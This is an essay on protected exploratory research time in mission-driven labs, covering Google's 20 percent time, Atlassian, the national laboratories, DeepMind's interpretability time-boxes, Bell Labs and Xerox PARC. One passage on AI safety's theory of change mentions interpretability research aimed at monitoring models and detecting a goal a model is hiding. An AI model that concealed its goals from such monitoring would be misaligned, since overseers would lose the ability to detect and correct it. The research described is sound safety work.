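# Protected Exploratory Time in Mission-Driven Research Labs

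## What is protected exploratory time?

Protected exploratory time is working time that an organisation sets aside for employees to pursue research of their own choosing, free from the ordinary demands of their jobs. The term is more useful in organisations with a specific mission, such as running a telephone network or keeping AI systems from causing harm, than in universities. Some of these organisations have paid for exploratory time even though their funders expect certain kinds of results, which such research does not appear to produce.

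A mission-driven lab is a research organisation whose work serves a stated purpose of its parent. The usual example is Bell Telephone Laboratories, which belonged to the American telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, put its staff at about 11,000. About 85 percent of its scientists and engineers were developing specific devices and systems for the telephone network or the military.

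Undirected work is research whose topic the researcher chooses, with no assigned product and no deadline. Google News began this way, as a prototype that someone at Google built in time the company had left open under a standing policy. In Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told future shareholders that they encouraged employees, "in addition to their regular projects", to spend 20 percent of their time on "what they think will most benefit Google". That policy is an example of protected exploratory time and of a fixed-share rule, which reserves a stated fraction of time or money for undirected work.

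Undirected work need not be basic research. Basic research aims at new knowledge without any particular application in view, according to the international definition reprinted in NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*. The Google News prototype was undirected because no manager had assigned it, but it had an application in view from the start.

Protected exploratory time requires more than ordinary professional latitude. *Going Underground*, a study of unofficial research inside a large technology company, distinguishes operational autonomy, the freedom to choose how to reach a set goal, from strategic autonomy, the freedom to set the goal. Corporate researchers usually have plenty of operational autonomy, but few companies grant them the strategic autonomy that undirected work requires.

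### Five forms

The most generous arrangement frees a whole research department to explore. The research division at Bell Labs had about 500 people, or 15 percent of the professional staff, and spent much of its budget on science with no specific practical objective. Managers steered the research mainly by deciding whom to hire. They employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, so most of what the staff found interesting had some chance of being relevant to communications.

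A company can instead give every employee part of the week for exploratory work. Google's 20 percent time and 3M's 15 percent time are the famous examples. The office software company Atlassian tried a 20 percent rule in 2008. One of its founders set aside $1 million to cover more than 70 engineers for six months, according to Stanford's *Innovation at Atlassian*.

An organisation can also reserve money and let staff compete for it. The US national laboratories add a charge to the cost of their other work and spend the proceeds on their own scientists' proposals. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) put the year's total at $1.01 billion across 2,648 projects, an average of about $380,000 per project. The total was 4.25 percent of the laboratories' cost base.

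Bootlegging is unofficial research that employees do without management's approval or against its wishes. Unlike a hobby, it is meant to benefit the company, and unlike work done under 3M's rule, it is hidden from senior managers. It depends on slack: time, money or equipment beyond what assigned work needs. Local managers often know about it and sometimes help with small sums. Employees usually bootleg because a new idea looks weak before anyone has gathered evidence for it. One product developer interviewed for *Going Underground* said it was "the wrong thing to ask management whether you should work on something new", because they always refuse. Criscuolo and ter Wal (2017) note in *Don't cramp my style!* that when they ask business students whether they would tolerate such projects, almost all say no. Bootlegging counts as *protected* time only where somebody in charge has decided not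 to intervene.

The newest form is a time-box, a limit set in advance on how long an exploration may run before someone reviews it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes how a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models handles projects that start from curiosity. Researchers set a period and follow their interest freely within it. When it ends, they look for a proxy task, a measurable task on which success is evidence of progress toward a goal that nobody can yet test. They may choose the task after the fact to fit their findings. If they cannot find one, they should treat that as a bad sign and extend the exploration at most once, again with a time limit.

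### Comparing schemes

Schemes with the same name can work very differently. *A Quick Look at 20% Time*, a brief survey of such policies for a client considering one, found that "20 percent time" meant real freedom at some firms but only permission to work extra unpaid hours at others. A scheme is better described by who chooses the topic, how much time is really free, whether equipment or computing comes with it, when anyone reviews the results, and who takes over a successful project.

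Researchers have less freedom to choose their topics under a budget levy than under a time rule. The U.S. Code defines laboratory-directed research as work that the director of a laboratory selects. The Department of Energy's current order for the programme, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), does require that individual researchers or small teams independently propose a significant number of the chosen projects. But a scientist whose proposal is not selected gets nothing, whereas a Google engineer with an unpopular idea still had a claim on some hours.

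Free time may not be worth much without equipment, as a chemist with a free afternoon and no laboratory would find. *A Quick Look at 20% Time* suggests that side-project time is most valuable where equipment is expensive to buy but costs very little to use for one more hour, since employees could never do the work at home. Its examples are chemistry at 3M and work with very large data sets. For researchers who experiment on large AI models, the equivalent is computing power, and without it they can do little with a free day except read.

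Review can come too early or too late. Requiring approval before people start destroys their sense of autonomy, but so does letting them work for six months on something worthless and then marking them down for it. According to the same survey, Atlassian let anyone start a project, asked for three uninvolved colleagues to vouch for it if it ran past five days, and brought in a founder at ten. The DeepMind team aims for a useful signal within two weeks. The national laboratories normally allow up to 36 months. Bell Labs had no agreed limit. Its managers gave senior scientists more latitude than new ones, and eventually asked a person whose work had stayed irrelevant to "return to the fold, or leave". Much of this variation probably reflects subject matter. Five days is enough to show that a software feature works but far too short to study the physics of a new material, and Nanda and colleagues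 accept that some kinds of research need longer time limits.

Somebody also has to adopt the projects that work. Over the first year of its trial, Atlassian (2009) recorded 48 projects, of which 16 went into products. Those 16 had mostly used one to five days of free time each. Once a developer had shown that an idea worked, a product manager took it over and the rest of the work happened in ordinary development time, so free time was a small part of the total. When nobody takes over, the company accumulates half-maintained tools that people like but cannot rely on, or has to tell their makers to drop them. *A Quick Look at 20% Time* reports both problems at Atlassian.

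### Nominal and effective free time

Protected-time schemes are most often misleading about how much time is really free. Under a 20 percent rule, an employee with a 40-hour week nominally has 8 free hours. If assigned work takes 38 hours, however, only 2 hours are free, or 5 percent of the week. To get the full 8 hours, the employee needs a manager to cut the assigned work to 32 hours, or else has to work 46. If assigned work fills all 40 hours, adding the free day makes a 48-hour week, which is 120 percent of the contracted hours.

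Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, used the same figure in 2013 when, as Yahoo's chief executive, she told its staff that Google's 20 percent time was "really 120% time", work that people did beyond their regular jobs. Business Insider reported the remark in *The 'Dirty Little Secret' About Google's 20% Time, According To Marissa Mayer*. Her description fits the founders' letter, which offered the 20 percent in addition to regular projects and did not mention reducing other work.

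Atlassian is the better case because it published a count. Its developers logged 248 days on their own projects in a year, which the company calculated was 1.1 percent of their time. That is about 26 minutes in a 40-hour week. Record-keeping was loose, and Atlassian thought the true figure could be two or three times higher, but even three times higher is only about 80 minutes, against a promised 8 hours. The founder's $1 million paid for the hours, but the developers' other work was not reduced to make room for them. In the company's own survey, developers named scheduling as by far the biggest obstacle, since releases were frequent and the pressure for features and fixes was constant. Many also disliked leaving their share of the work to teammates, especially on small teams.

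One remedy is for a whole team to take its free time in the same week, so that nobody leaves colleagues with extra work. Atlassian's *Innovation Week* (2012) describes this format, which teams had already used to ship 12 features and improvements. It gave participants time they could actually use, but they had to state beforehand what they would build and how it would help the product or the company, which left them a little less free to work on ideas they could not yet defend.

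Researchers can also spend more time exploring than policy allows. Neptune, the pseudonymous company in *Going Underground*, gave its researchers no free time and audited how they spent their hours. In an anonymous survey, 238 of its senior scientists and engineers recalled spending an average of about 14 percent of their working week on unofficial projects three years earlier. That is between five and six hours a week, many times what Atlassian's developers managed under an official 20 percent rule. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from senior researchers' memories and the other from an incomplete log kept by programmers. But the difference is large enough to make a written policy poor evidence of how much free time people had.

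### The dispute over justification

These arrangements all reflect a disagreement about whether researchers should have to justify a project before it starts. A theory of impact explains in advance how a piece of research will lead to its intended outcome. AI safety researchers more often call this a theory of change. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of research programmes, gives one for the kind of interpretability that DeepMind's team favours. In this theory, researchers apply fairly simple tools to concrete problems, which quickly yields ways to monitor and control models. Those methods then help people detect, for instance, a goal that a model is hiding. Writing these steps down is useful because critics can then challenge any one of them.

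Nanda and colleagues argue for "focused" projects, which start from a theory of change, pick a problem on the path it describes, and then choose a proxy task. They think researchers fool themselves easily and that a question can be absorbing without being important. They also expect researchers to do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because many enjoy it most. If they are right, a lab that lets researchers choose their own projects will get too much of it.

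The opposing view is that this test screens out the best work. In a comment on the DeepMind post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs beforehand, and invited readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Nelson had made a more careful version of the argument six decades earlier. Successful basic research tends to pay off in many applications that nobody can predict, so it makes little sense to approve or reject it on the strength of any single one. Good researchers also often sense that a line of work is promising well before they can explain why, so a research director who demands reasons will miss it. Nelson limited his argument to companies with a wide range of products, which can use whatever the research turns up, but enthusiasts tend to drop this condition. A firm with a narrow range often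 should not fund basic research at all.

In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) answered the DeepMind team with the story of Galileo. After showing the Venetian Senate that his telescope could pick out distant ships, Galileo had his salary doubled, then pointed the telescope at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo was working on the great astronomical question of his day, not idling, and Bau agreed and revised the text. If anything, the correction helps his case, because Galileo had an excellent question even though he could not have supplied a theory of impact. A lab may be able to judge the quality of a question when it cannot judge the payoff.

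Reserved time is a compromise between these positions. The organisation requires a justification for most projects but exempts a fixed portion of time, which caps what it can lose. It then has to defend that portion as a whole, which is easier than defending each project in it. Suppose ten projects each have an independent one-in-ten chance of paying off. Each will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. However, nobody knows the true success rate for undirected work or how much a typical success is worth. Some organisations reserve time for reasons that don't depend on the success rate. The Department of Energy attributes its laboratories' discretionary research to a wish to keep them intellectually alive, quick to respond to new developments and able to retain their best people. But a lab that wants discoveries for its money needs a rough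 idea of the rate. The DeepMind team agrees that ideally "some fraction of the field" should follow curiosity alone, but even that team reports internal disagreement about how much priority to give such work.

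## How did Bell Labs combine freedom with a telephone company's mission?

Bell Labs gave one department the freedom to explore, rather than setting aside hours of the week as Google and Atlassian did. Its researchers made up less than 5 percent of the payroll. Most other employees worked on assigned projects under an ordinary boss. The researchers usually chose their own problems, but managers had already chosen the researchers, the fields and many of the colleagues they would talk to. Most of the time, those choices kept the work useful to a telephone company.

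### Who paid

The federal government let AT&T run most of the country's telephone service as a regulated monopoly, provided that it stayed in communications and licensed its patents cheaply. A few pennies of every dollar that customers spent on long-distance calls went to research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, according to Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*. This funding was steady because customers couldn't switch to another telephone company.

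Bell Labs researchers did not have to raise their own funding. In *John R. Pierce*, an oral history recorded after he had left Bell Labs to teach at Caltech, Pierce (1979) said that Caltech professors depended on whichever government agency funded them. At Bell Labs, he said, "the money all came from one place", and the managers who handed it out took a lasting interest in the work.

The monopoly also made it sensible for AT&T to support projects that took decades, which few competitive firms would have done. If a researcher found a better way to carry calls, AT&T would still be running the network when the idea was ready, and no rival could introduce it first. Gertner (2026) recounts in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* that Bell Labs engineers first sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s.

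A monopoly was not enough by itself, however. Gertner points out that telephone companies in other countries did not fund solid-state physics or the mathematics of communication. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told him that one could only speculate about why the managers of the 1940s had funded this work. They may even have seen that competitors would profit from the results. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by giving up its existing transistor patent rights and agreeing to stay out of the computer business. Computers turned out to be one of the transistor's most important uses. The company could therefore capture the value of research to its telephone service, but much of the remaining value went to other firms.

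### Control without orders

James Fisk, president of Bell Labs when Nelson studied it, said that among a thousand scientific problems, a hundred or so would be interesting but "only one or two will be truly rewarding", both to science and to the company. He wanted an atmosphere that made picking those one or two "a matter of individual responsibility and essentially automatic". His numbers were only illustrative, but taken literally they mean that a researcher guided by interest alone would pick a rewarding problem once or twice in a hundred tries, so Fisk was relying heavily on the atmosphere to guide the choice.

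In *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, Gilliam describes the researchers as having a long leash inside a narrow fence. They could take their time and explore, but they knew that whatever they settled on should have some bearing on the telephone system.

Bell Labs kept research close to the company's mission mostly through hiring. It chose which fields to hire in, and it tended to attract scientists who liked devices as well as theory, so many of them found practical problems interesting without prompting. It also hired more people in fields that showed results. In 1946 only a handful of people at Bell Labs worked on solid-state physics, the study of how solids such as crystals behave. As that work began to look promising, its leaders' requests for more staff carried more weight, and the field grew without anyone having to order researchers to change fields.

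Some researchers drifted into new fields anyway. Managers avoided forbidding this, partly because the best way to find out whether a field is promising is to do some work in it. If the work went well, colleagues joined in and the company hired outsiders to help. If it went badly, the researchers faced informal pressure to stop. Formal bans would also have made recruiting harder. Bell Labs did not pay especially well for an industrial laboratory, and Nelson thought it recruited such good people because they could go on behaving like scientists there.

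In return, researchers owed their colleagues help. Gilliam says the one firm rule was that nobody could refuse a request from the engineers or from another researcher. Nelson describes a milder norm in the project he studied, where people dropped their own work to help if the problem seemed interesting and important. Researchers learned from these requests what was going wrong in the telephone system, and some of the requests led to new research. Having research, development and systems engineering in the same building helped.

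Bell Labs also deliberately brought problems and researchers together. About 10 percent of its staff were systems engineers, who studied both the telephone network and the latest research and looked for ways to connect them. They knew which parts wore out, what repairs cost and where a technical obstacle was holding up service. In Gilliam's example, a systems engineer who noticed that the company was spending a fortune on maintaining wires in certain climates could bring the problem to the metallurgists with many of the practical constraints already worked out. Solving a dull problem like this could save a great deal of money. One former Bell Labs chemist liked to say that a new plastic covering for telephone cables had saved more than the laboratory's whole research budget for the decade when colleagues developed it.

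Systems engineers were a large expense for Bell Labs, and a lab that copies its researchers' freedom without them is copying the cheaper half of the arrangement. At times Bell Labs had about as many systems engineers as basic researchers, and the engineers were skilled enough to do research themselves.

### How the transistor came about

The transistor is the best-documented test of how this worked. It is a small amplifier, a device in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger one. Before 1947 engineers used vacuum tubes to amplify signals, but tubes were bulky and fragile and wasted power as heat.

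Transistors are made of semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals. Two kinds of charge move through them: negative electrons, and "holes", which behave like positive charges. Adding traces of other elements can produce an n-type crystal, which has more electrons, or a p-type crystal, which has more holes. Physicists call the more numerous kind of charge the majority carriers and the scarcer kind the minority carriers. A theory published in 1931 implied that both kinds were always present, but for years almost everyone in the field ignored the minority carriers.

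In the summer of 1945 William Shockley, a physicist back from war work, persuaded Mervin Kelly, the director of research, to put the laboratory's solid-state physicists in one department. Shockley ran it with Stanley Morgan, and the semiconductor programme began in 1946. Two experimenters already at Bell Labs, Walter Brattain and Gerald Pearson, joined the semiconductor group, along with a physical chemist, a circuit expert and John Bardeen, a theorist from outside the laboratory. The whole department cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors.

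Shockley badly wanted to build a semiconductor amplifier, but the company did not make that the project's purpose. According to Nelson, the early project reports gave the aim as advancing knowledge of semiconductors and did not mention amplifiers. They mentioned practical devices only as examples of what might come out of the work. Managers found the project attractive because it might benefit so many different devices.

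Shockley's first serious design relied on the field effect. He planned to apply an electric field to a piece of semiconductor without touching it, which would change the number of electrons free to move inside and therefore the current. He calculated that the device would amplify. In experiments during 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted, and sometimes it went in the wrong direction.

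Shockley asked Bardeen to find out why. Bardeen proposed that electrons were trapped in "surface states" on the material, where they shielded its interior from the field. The group then turned from building an amplifier to studying surfaces, partly to test Bardeen's theory and partly in the hope of rescuing Shockley's design.

In one of these experiments, late in 1947, Bardeen and Brattain placed two metal contacts very close together on a crystal of n-type germanium, each in its own battery circuit. When they connected one battery, the current in the other circuit rose. They had an amplifier, which became the point-contact transistor, but it did not work on the principle they had been pursuing, and they had not been looking for this effect. The most obvious explanation was that holes, the minority carriers in n-type germanium, were flowing through the crystal from one contact to the other,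 so the group could no longer ignore minority carriers.

Shockley now saw another way to build an amplifier. In his junction transistor, a thin p-type layer lies between two n-type layers. A small change in voltage across one junction changes how many electrons cross the middle layer as minority carriers, and this produces a larger change in voltage in the output circuit. Shockley worked out the principle on paper, but no one built a reliable device until 1951. The junction transistor proved sturdier than the point-contact version and became the standard design.

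Unusually, Kelly then had a separate group under Jack Morton turn the point-contact transistor into a product and kept Shockley in research. Researchers at Bell Labs were generally not supposed to take a device beyond a simple working model. In a 1950 speech to Britain's Royal Society, quoted in Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, Kelly justified this policy by saying that scientists who move even into early development lose touch with their field, and that many eventually stop producing research. The rule also protected researchers' free time, which developing a successful invention can take up just as routine work can.

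By 1950 Bell Labs had more people developing the transistor than researching it, and it spent more on making the device reliable and cheap than it had spent on the research. Early transistors could change their behaviour when somebody slammed a door. Some of the most important later steps came from assigned work. In the early 1950s Bell Labs assigned the chemist Morris Tanenbaum to find a better material than germanium. After months of frustration, he returned to the laboratory one evening in March 1955, tried a different way of connecting wires to a piece of silicon, and wrote in his notebook that the resulting transistor "should be a cinch to make".

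The transistor is a poor example of either pure curiosity or planning. Managers decided to expand the field, bring the people together and hand the result to developers, and Shockley pointed Bardeen to a practical failure. But nobody drew up a schedule or assigned the crucial experiment, and the group was free from pressure for practical results for about two years before the discovery. Nelson could not tell how much Shockley steered the others by authority and how much by getting them interested. Shockley and the company had chosen the topic between them, so the work was only partly undirected.

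### Nelson's case for letting scientists choose

Nelson used this history to explain why a profit-making company might rationally let its scientists choose their own projects. He argued that the person who knows most about the options should decide, and that in basic research this is usually the scientist doing the work. That knowledge includes hunches that a good researcher cannot yet defend but can often explain clearly after a success.

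The options also change as the work goes on. Bell Labs could not have listed the possible amplifier designs in 1946 and picked the best, because the successful design depended on something nobody had properly noticed. The project went through three designs, and each failure or surprise changed what was worth trying next. If every change of direction had needed approval from the top, executives would have spent their time deciding questions that the researchers understood better.

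Nelson argued that scientists who are free to change projects sort themselves somewhat as businesses do in a market. Curiosity, reputation and their future at the laboratory give researchers good reasons to leave a project that is going nowhere, and exciting results attract people to a project. He admitted that the comparison was loose, because scientists have nothing as clear as prices to guide them. Luck also matters, and someone who jumps from project to project may never finish anything. But he thought that producing good new ideas probably mattered more to a laboratory than dividing its staff perfectly among the ideas it already had.

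AT&T met Nelson's condition that a company have a wide range of products, but the argument also requires the scientists' aims to match the company's reasonably well. At Bell Labs they did, largely because of hiring. The work also must not require many people to coordinate their decisions, because an individual, unlike a central manager, cannot see what everyone is doing. In the semiconductor group, only a few people needed to coordinate closely, and they were in constant contact.

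Bell Labs seems to have understood in practice a gap in this reasoning. A scientist may know better than the director whether an idea is scientifically promising, but has no such advantage in knowing what the telephone system needs. A repair manager may know more about that than either of them. Researchers learned about those needs from systems engineers and through the duty to help, and could then make better use of their freedom.

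Nelson's evidence is also weaker than his reasoning. He studied only one project, which was already famous for its success. He relied heavily on Bell Labs' own records and staff, and remarked that the organisation liked "to toot its horn". He gave no count of the hunches that came to nothing. He warned against generalising from a single case, and he thought a university with scientists who cared about devices could also have invented the transistor. A group at Purdue University had been doing work that might have led to it.

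### How free were they?

Bell Labs gave its researchers less freedom than is popularly believed, especially in its early years. In 1927 the physicist Clinton Davisson showed by experiment that electrons can behave like waves, which won him a share of a Nobel Prize ten years later. His assigned research had grown out of a patent dispute over vacuum tubes. He studied electron waves out of his own curiosity, and he had to persuade management to allow it because Bell Labs had no policy of free research. Management agreed, and his work unexpectedly helped draw Shockley to Bell Labs.

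Karl Jansky was less fortunate. Bell Labs hired him in 1928 to study the noise that spoiled transatlantic radio calls. He built a rotating antenna, found a faint, steady hiss he could not explain, and by the end of 1932 had worked out that it came from beyond the solar system. This discovery began radio astronomy. Because he made it during an assigned project, the test of his freedom was whether he could follow it up.

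Jansky mostly could not continue studying star noise, but people have argued ever since about whether anyone stopped him. His supervisor, Harald Friis, insisted that nobody had. "He had a free hand," Friis told a Bell Labs public relations man in NRAO's *Interview with Harald T. Friis, 17 February 1965* (1965). Friis thought Jansky had finished the job and that further progress had to wait for better equipment. Jansky's widow was furious when she heard about Friis's denials. She remembered her husband coming home from one planning meeting after another with the same story. Friis would ask what he wanted to do next, Jansky would say star noise, and Friis would agree that they must do it someday but suggest that something else was more important for now.

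Jansky's letters to his family at the time, which Kellermann and Bouton (2023) examined in *A New Window on the Universe*, make it clear that he understood the importance of his discovery and wanted to continue. Jansky also told Grote Reber, a young radio engineer, that he had proposed building a dish antenna 100 feet across and was told it lay outside the company's business. Friis dismissed the story of the dish as fiction, claiming that nobody at the time had even thought of building a big one. That claim was wrong, because in 1937 Reber built a dish more than 31 feet across beside his mother's house, with his own money, after learning that Bell Labs planned no more work on the subject.

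The evidence doesn't fully support the claim in Invention & Technology's history that management barred Jansky outright from studying star noise. No such order has been found, and he returned to the subject briefly. The Depression had also cut the staff's pay, and later there was defence work to do. Yet a supervisor can end a line of research without forbidding it, by always having more urgent work to assign. Nelson, writing when Bell Labs was at its height, listed Jansky among the first-rate people it had asked to change direction.

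Some of this improved under Kelly, who became director of research in 1936. Two years later he set up a small group, including Shockley, whose members could choose their own problems within solid-state physics. He warned his superiors in 1940 that such work would not "bring immediate results applicable to our business" but thought it might matter a great deal later. He did not extend the privilege to everyone. Even in the 1960s, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had trouble getting away from their daily duties to do astronomy, according to *Serendipitous Discoveries in Radio Astronomy* (Kellermann and Sheets, 1983). They detected faint radiation left over from the early universe with a Bell Labs antenna that decade and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

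Business Week took a cynical view in 1954, calling the freedom partly "illusory" because the laboratory picked people who would do what it wanted without being pushed. That is a fair description of the hiring policy, but it doesn't settle whether the freedom was real. A physicist who already wants to study semiconductors loses little freedom by working for a company that wants them studied, while someone like Jansky, whose interests change after he arrives, loses more.

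Claude Shannon comes closest to the legend of freedom at Bell Labs. He founded information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry, and then spent part of his time at the Labs building chess machines and riding a unicycle down the halls. Most of these stories date from after he became famous. Before that, he had worked on codes, gun aiming and more efficient telephone transmission, and engineers often asked him for advice. When he left for MIT in 1956, he wrote to his supervisor that his freedom had always seemed to him "something of a special favor". Gilliam adds that he achieved little with it compared with his earlier work. That may be true, but one man's career after such a major discovery is weak evidence of how freedom affects people in general.

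Pierce had the opposite problem, too much freedom too soon. When he arrived in 1936, someone told him to do research on vacuum tubes, which he knew almost nothing about, and then left him alone. He found this "close to cruel and unusual punishment". Some of his nearby colleagues seemed secretive, although later accounts describe everyone as helpful. Shockley and a few others did help, and by talking to people he gradually learned which tubes the company needed. "Too much freedom is horrible," he concluded, guessing that for every person who needed more freedom, ten needed more help finding their way.

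Gilliam is rather generous in treating this as the system working exactly as it should because Pierce found useful problems. Pierce was exceptionally able and went on to run a research division, and people who floundered in the same position were less likely to end up giving oral histories. Pierce himself preferred something in between. He liked the Bell Labs mathematician David Slepian's advice that research should be "random in the small, but not in the large", meaning that nobody should dictate a researcher's next step, but it helps to have colleagues exploring the same area.

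Even senior researchers were not free to pursue an idea on their own once it needed a lot of money and other people's time. In 1954, for a talk to radio engineers, Pierce began calculating how communications satellites might work, and he published the results the next year. By 1958 he and a colleague, Rudolf Kompfner, wanted to bounce signals off a large metal-coated balloon in orbit. Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, thought it was not a very good idea. He retired in 1959, and his successor, Fisk, was more willing to believe that satellites might be useful. NASA launched the balloon, called Echo, in August 1960, and it carried a voice signal from the West Coast to the East.

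## What did Xerox PARC's freedom produce, and who gained from it?

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, hoping to match Bell Labs. Over the next decade, PARC's researchers built a personal computer with overlapping windows, a network to connect it to others, and a laser printer. Xerox earned a fortune from the printer. Much of the money from the other inventions went to other companies, some of which PARC researchers founded.

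### Why a copier company paid for it

In the 1960s Xerox grew rich by charging for copies rather than for copiers. Its 914 copier cost about $2,000 to make when typical office machines sold for $300, so the company leased it for $95 a month and charged 4 cents for every copy beyond the first 2,000 each month. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day, which over 20 working days added roughly $1,500 a month to the lease. Xerox's revenue grew from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972, as Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) recount in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*.

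By the end of the 1960s this growth was slowing. In 1969 the chief executive, Peter McColough, bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars. Jack Goldman, the head of research, told him that a company in the computer business needed a research laboratory for it. Executives at the new computer division wanted the money spent on products they could sell instead, but Xerox overruled them, according to History of Computer Communications. McColough told a meeting of security analysts that Xerox would lead in "the architecture of information". His speechwriter later admitted that neither of them had a specific definition in mind, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), which draws on interviews with many of the early staff.

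Goldman hired an old friend, the physicist George Pake, to run the laboratory, which was within cycling distance of Stanford University and about 3,000 miles from headquarters. Lampson (1988), one of PARC's leading computer scientists, wrote that Pake left the researchers free to pursue their ideas without interference from the rest of Xerox. Alan Kay, who ran a small group there, remembered the offer as "10 years of blank-check funding".

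The freedom had limits. In December 1972 a Rolling Stone article about PARC's "computer bums" embarrassed Xerox. Management warned the researchers that it would close the laboratory if anything similar happened again, and they soon had to wear security badges.

### How the computer researchers chose their work

Pake brought in Robert Taylor to recruit computer scientists. Taylor had run computing research at ARPA, the US military's research agency, and his laboratory's core staff came from ARPA-funded projects. Most computers at the time were large machines that many people shared. Taylor's recruits wanted computers that would help individuals think and communicate, an ambition Lampson traces to J. C. R. Licklider, one of Taylor's predecessors at ARPA. As at Bell Labs, hiring set much of the lab's direction before anyone started work.

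Managers didn't assign projects, and researchers didn't need their approval to start one. A researcher who thought something was important started on it and tried to persuade others to help, which the staff called "Tom Sawyering", after the boy who gets his friends to paint a fence for him. A project's support depended on how many people joined. Taylor also held regular meetings in a room full of beanbags, where people presented new ideas and received frank and sometimes brutal criticism, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*.

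PARC's researchers also expected to use what they built. Kay recalled a "blood oath" among the founders to build only systems that could serve 100 users. Daily use exposed faults quickly, but it also narrowed the researchers' view of what other people needed. Lampson admits that they overlooked spreadsheets, probably because a research laboratory had little use for them beyond its annual budget and purchase orders.

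Another of their principles was to build machines five to ten years before anyone could sell them at a sensible price. Lampson estimated that their computer, the Alto, would have cost $40,000 as a product in 1974. Ten years later, a personal computer with four times the memory but a smaller display cost about $3,500. This slack was expensive, but it let the researchers work out what to do with cheap computers before such machines existed.

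PARC's researchers chose their own projects, but most of those projects served a shared purpose. Lampson describes a clear goal without a "grand plan". Even the goal varied from person to person. When IEEE Spectrum asked early employees about PARC's charter, Taylor talked about helping office workers handle information, while the programmer Dan Ingalls remembered "a sort of open agenda".

Richard Shoup's work fell outside the common interest at PARC. He built Superpaint, an early system for painting in colour on a computer screen, which later won Emmy awards for him and Xerox. Most people who walked past the screen stopped to look, but some colleagues had no interest in painting with a computer. PARC hired Alvy Ray Smith to help explore what the system could do, then let his contract lapse after six months. Shoup continued with support from Kay's group until he left in 1979 to sell his own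 paint system. He had more freedom than Karl Jansky had at Bell Labs, but he couldn't interest enough people to build a field.

### The Alto, Ethernet and Smalltalk

The Alto began in September 1972, when Lampson and the hardware designer Chuck Thacker asked Kay whether he had any money. He had about $250,000 set aside for other equipment, and they offered to build him a computer instead. Lampson wanted a very cheap version of a large shared computer, Thacker wanted a much faster small one, and Kay wanted a machine that children could carry around.

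A Xerox executive insisted that a major hardware project would take 18 months, and Thacker bet that he could do it in three. He and Ed McCreight started building the Alto on 22 November 1972. Four weeks later, in *Why Alto*, Lampson (1972) set out possible uses for the machine and argued that it would be cheap enough for every member of the laboratory to have one. The first Alto was running by 1 April 1973, a little over four months after they began. By 1976 about 200 were in use at PARC and elsewhere in Xerox.

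Lampson's memo also proposed linking the machines with a cable, an idea that became Ethernet. A computer with a message to send waits until the cable is quiet, then transmits it with the recipient's address attached. If two messages collide, each sender waits a random interval and tries again. Thacker had the basic idea, partly from a radio network at the University of Hawaii, but Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs spent a year making it work. Boggs was an amateur radio operator, and a later PARC manager thought this helped, because radio operators expect messages to get lost and plan for it. By the time PARC issued its technical report *Ethernet* (1975), the network had 100 machines on a kilometre of cable.

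Smalltalk was a programming language that Kay wanted children to be able to use. Its programs consist of objects that send one another messages. Kay told two colleagues that they could define such a language on one page, then worked from four to eight each morning for two weeks to show how. Ingalls got the language running. Programs in Smalltalk were so short that two people could write a whole system in an afternoon, and Kay said that overlapping windows came from one such afternoon. Diana Merry first made the windows work on the Alto in 1973.

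In early 1975 Ingalls demonstrated Smalltalk to the whole of PARC. Colleagues asked for the code that moved blocks of the picture around the screen, and within two months people were using it throughout the centre. It spread easily because everyone used the same kind of machine. But Smalltalk became harder to use as it became more powerful. Kay had originally intended it for children, and he thought it "terrible" that they could not use the 1980 version.

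### The laser printer

The laser printer, PARC's most profitable product, began as an unauthorized project at another Xerox laboratory, in Webster, New York. Gary Starkweather, an optical engineer there, wanted to use a laser to draw a computer's output directly onto the drum of a copier. His boss rejected the idea in 1969, according to The Wall Street Journal (2020). Starkweather ignored an instruction to work on something else and continued in a back room behind a black curtain. When he heard about the new laboratory in California, he threatened to resign unless Xerox moved him there. ETHW, a website on the history of engineering, gives this account from Malcolm Gladwell's article in The New Yorker.

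Goldman recalled that George White, a Xerox vice president, asked him to take Starkweather because nobody in Rochester, the company's base near Webster, would listen to him. Starkweather moved to PARC in 1971 and built a working printer in less than nine months, according to The New York Times. His colleague Ron Rider designed the electronics that turned text into signals for the laser. The resulting machine, based on an ordinary Xerox copier, printed a page a second at 500 dots per inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ronald Rider* (2023).

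Getting Xerox to sell the laser printer took longer than building it. In 1972 a national laboratory at Livermore invited bids for five laser printers. A Xerox executive with a background in accounting refused to bid because the company might lose $150,000 on repairs. Two years later, a committee in Rochester seemed about to choose a rival technology. About a week before the decision, Goldman commandeered a plane and flew two vice presidents to California to see the laser printer working. The committee chose the laser but insisted on basing the product on a new series of copiers, which delayed its release until 1977. The printer, the 9700, weighed more than a ton and cost $295,000.

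The laser printer became one of Xerox's best-selling products, and the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Gary K. Starkweather* credits the original with making billions. IEEE Spectrum goes further and says that its profits repaid Xerox's whole investment in PARC's first decade, with interest. Neither source publishes accounts to support its claim, and "billions" might mean sales rather than profit. PARC gave Starkweather permission to work openly, colleagues who could build the electronics, and a building full of computers whose users wanted something to print on, but its freedom did not produce the original idea.

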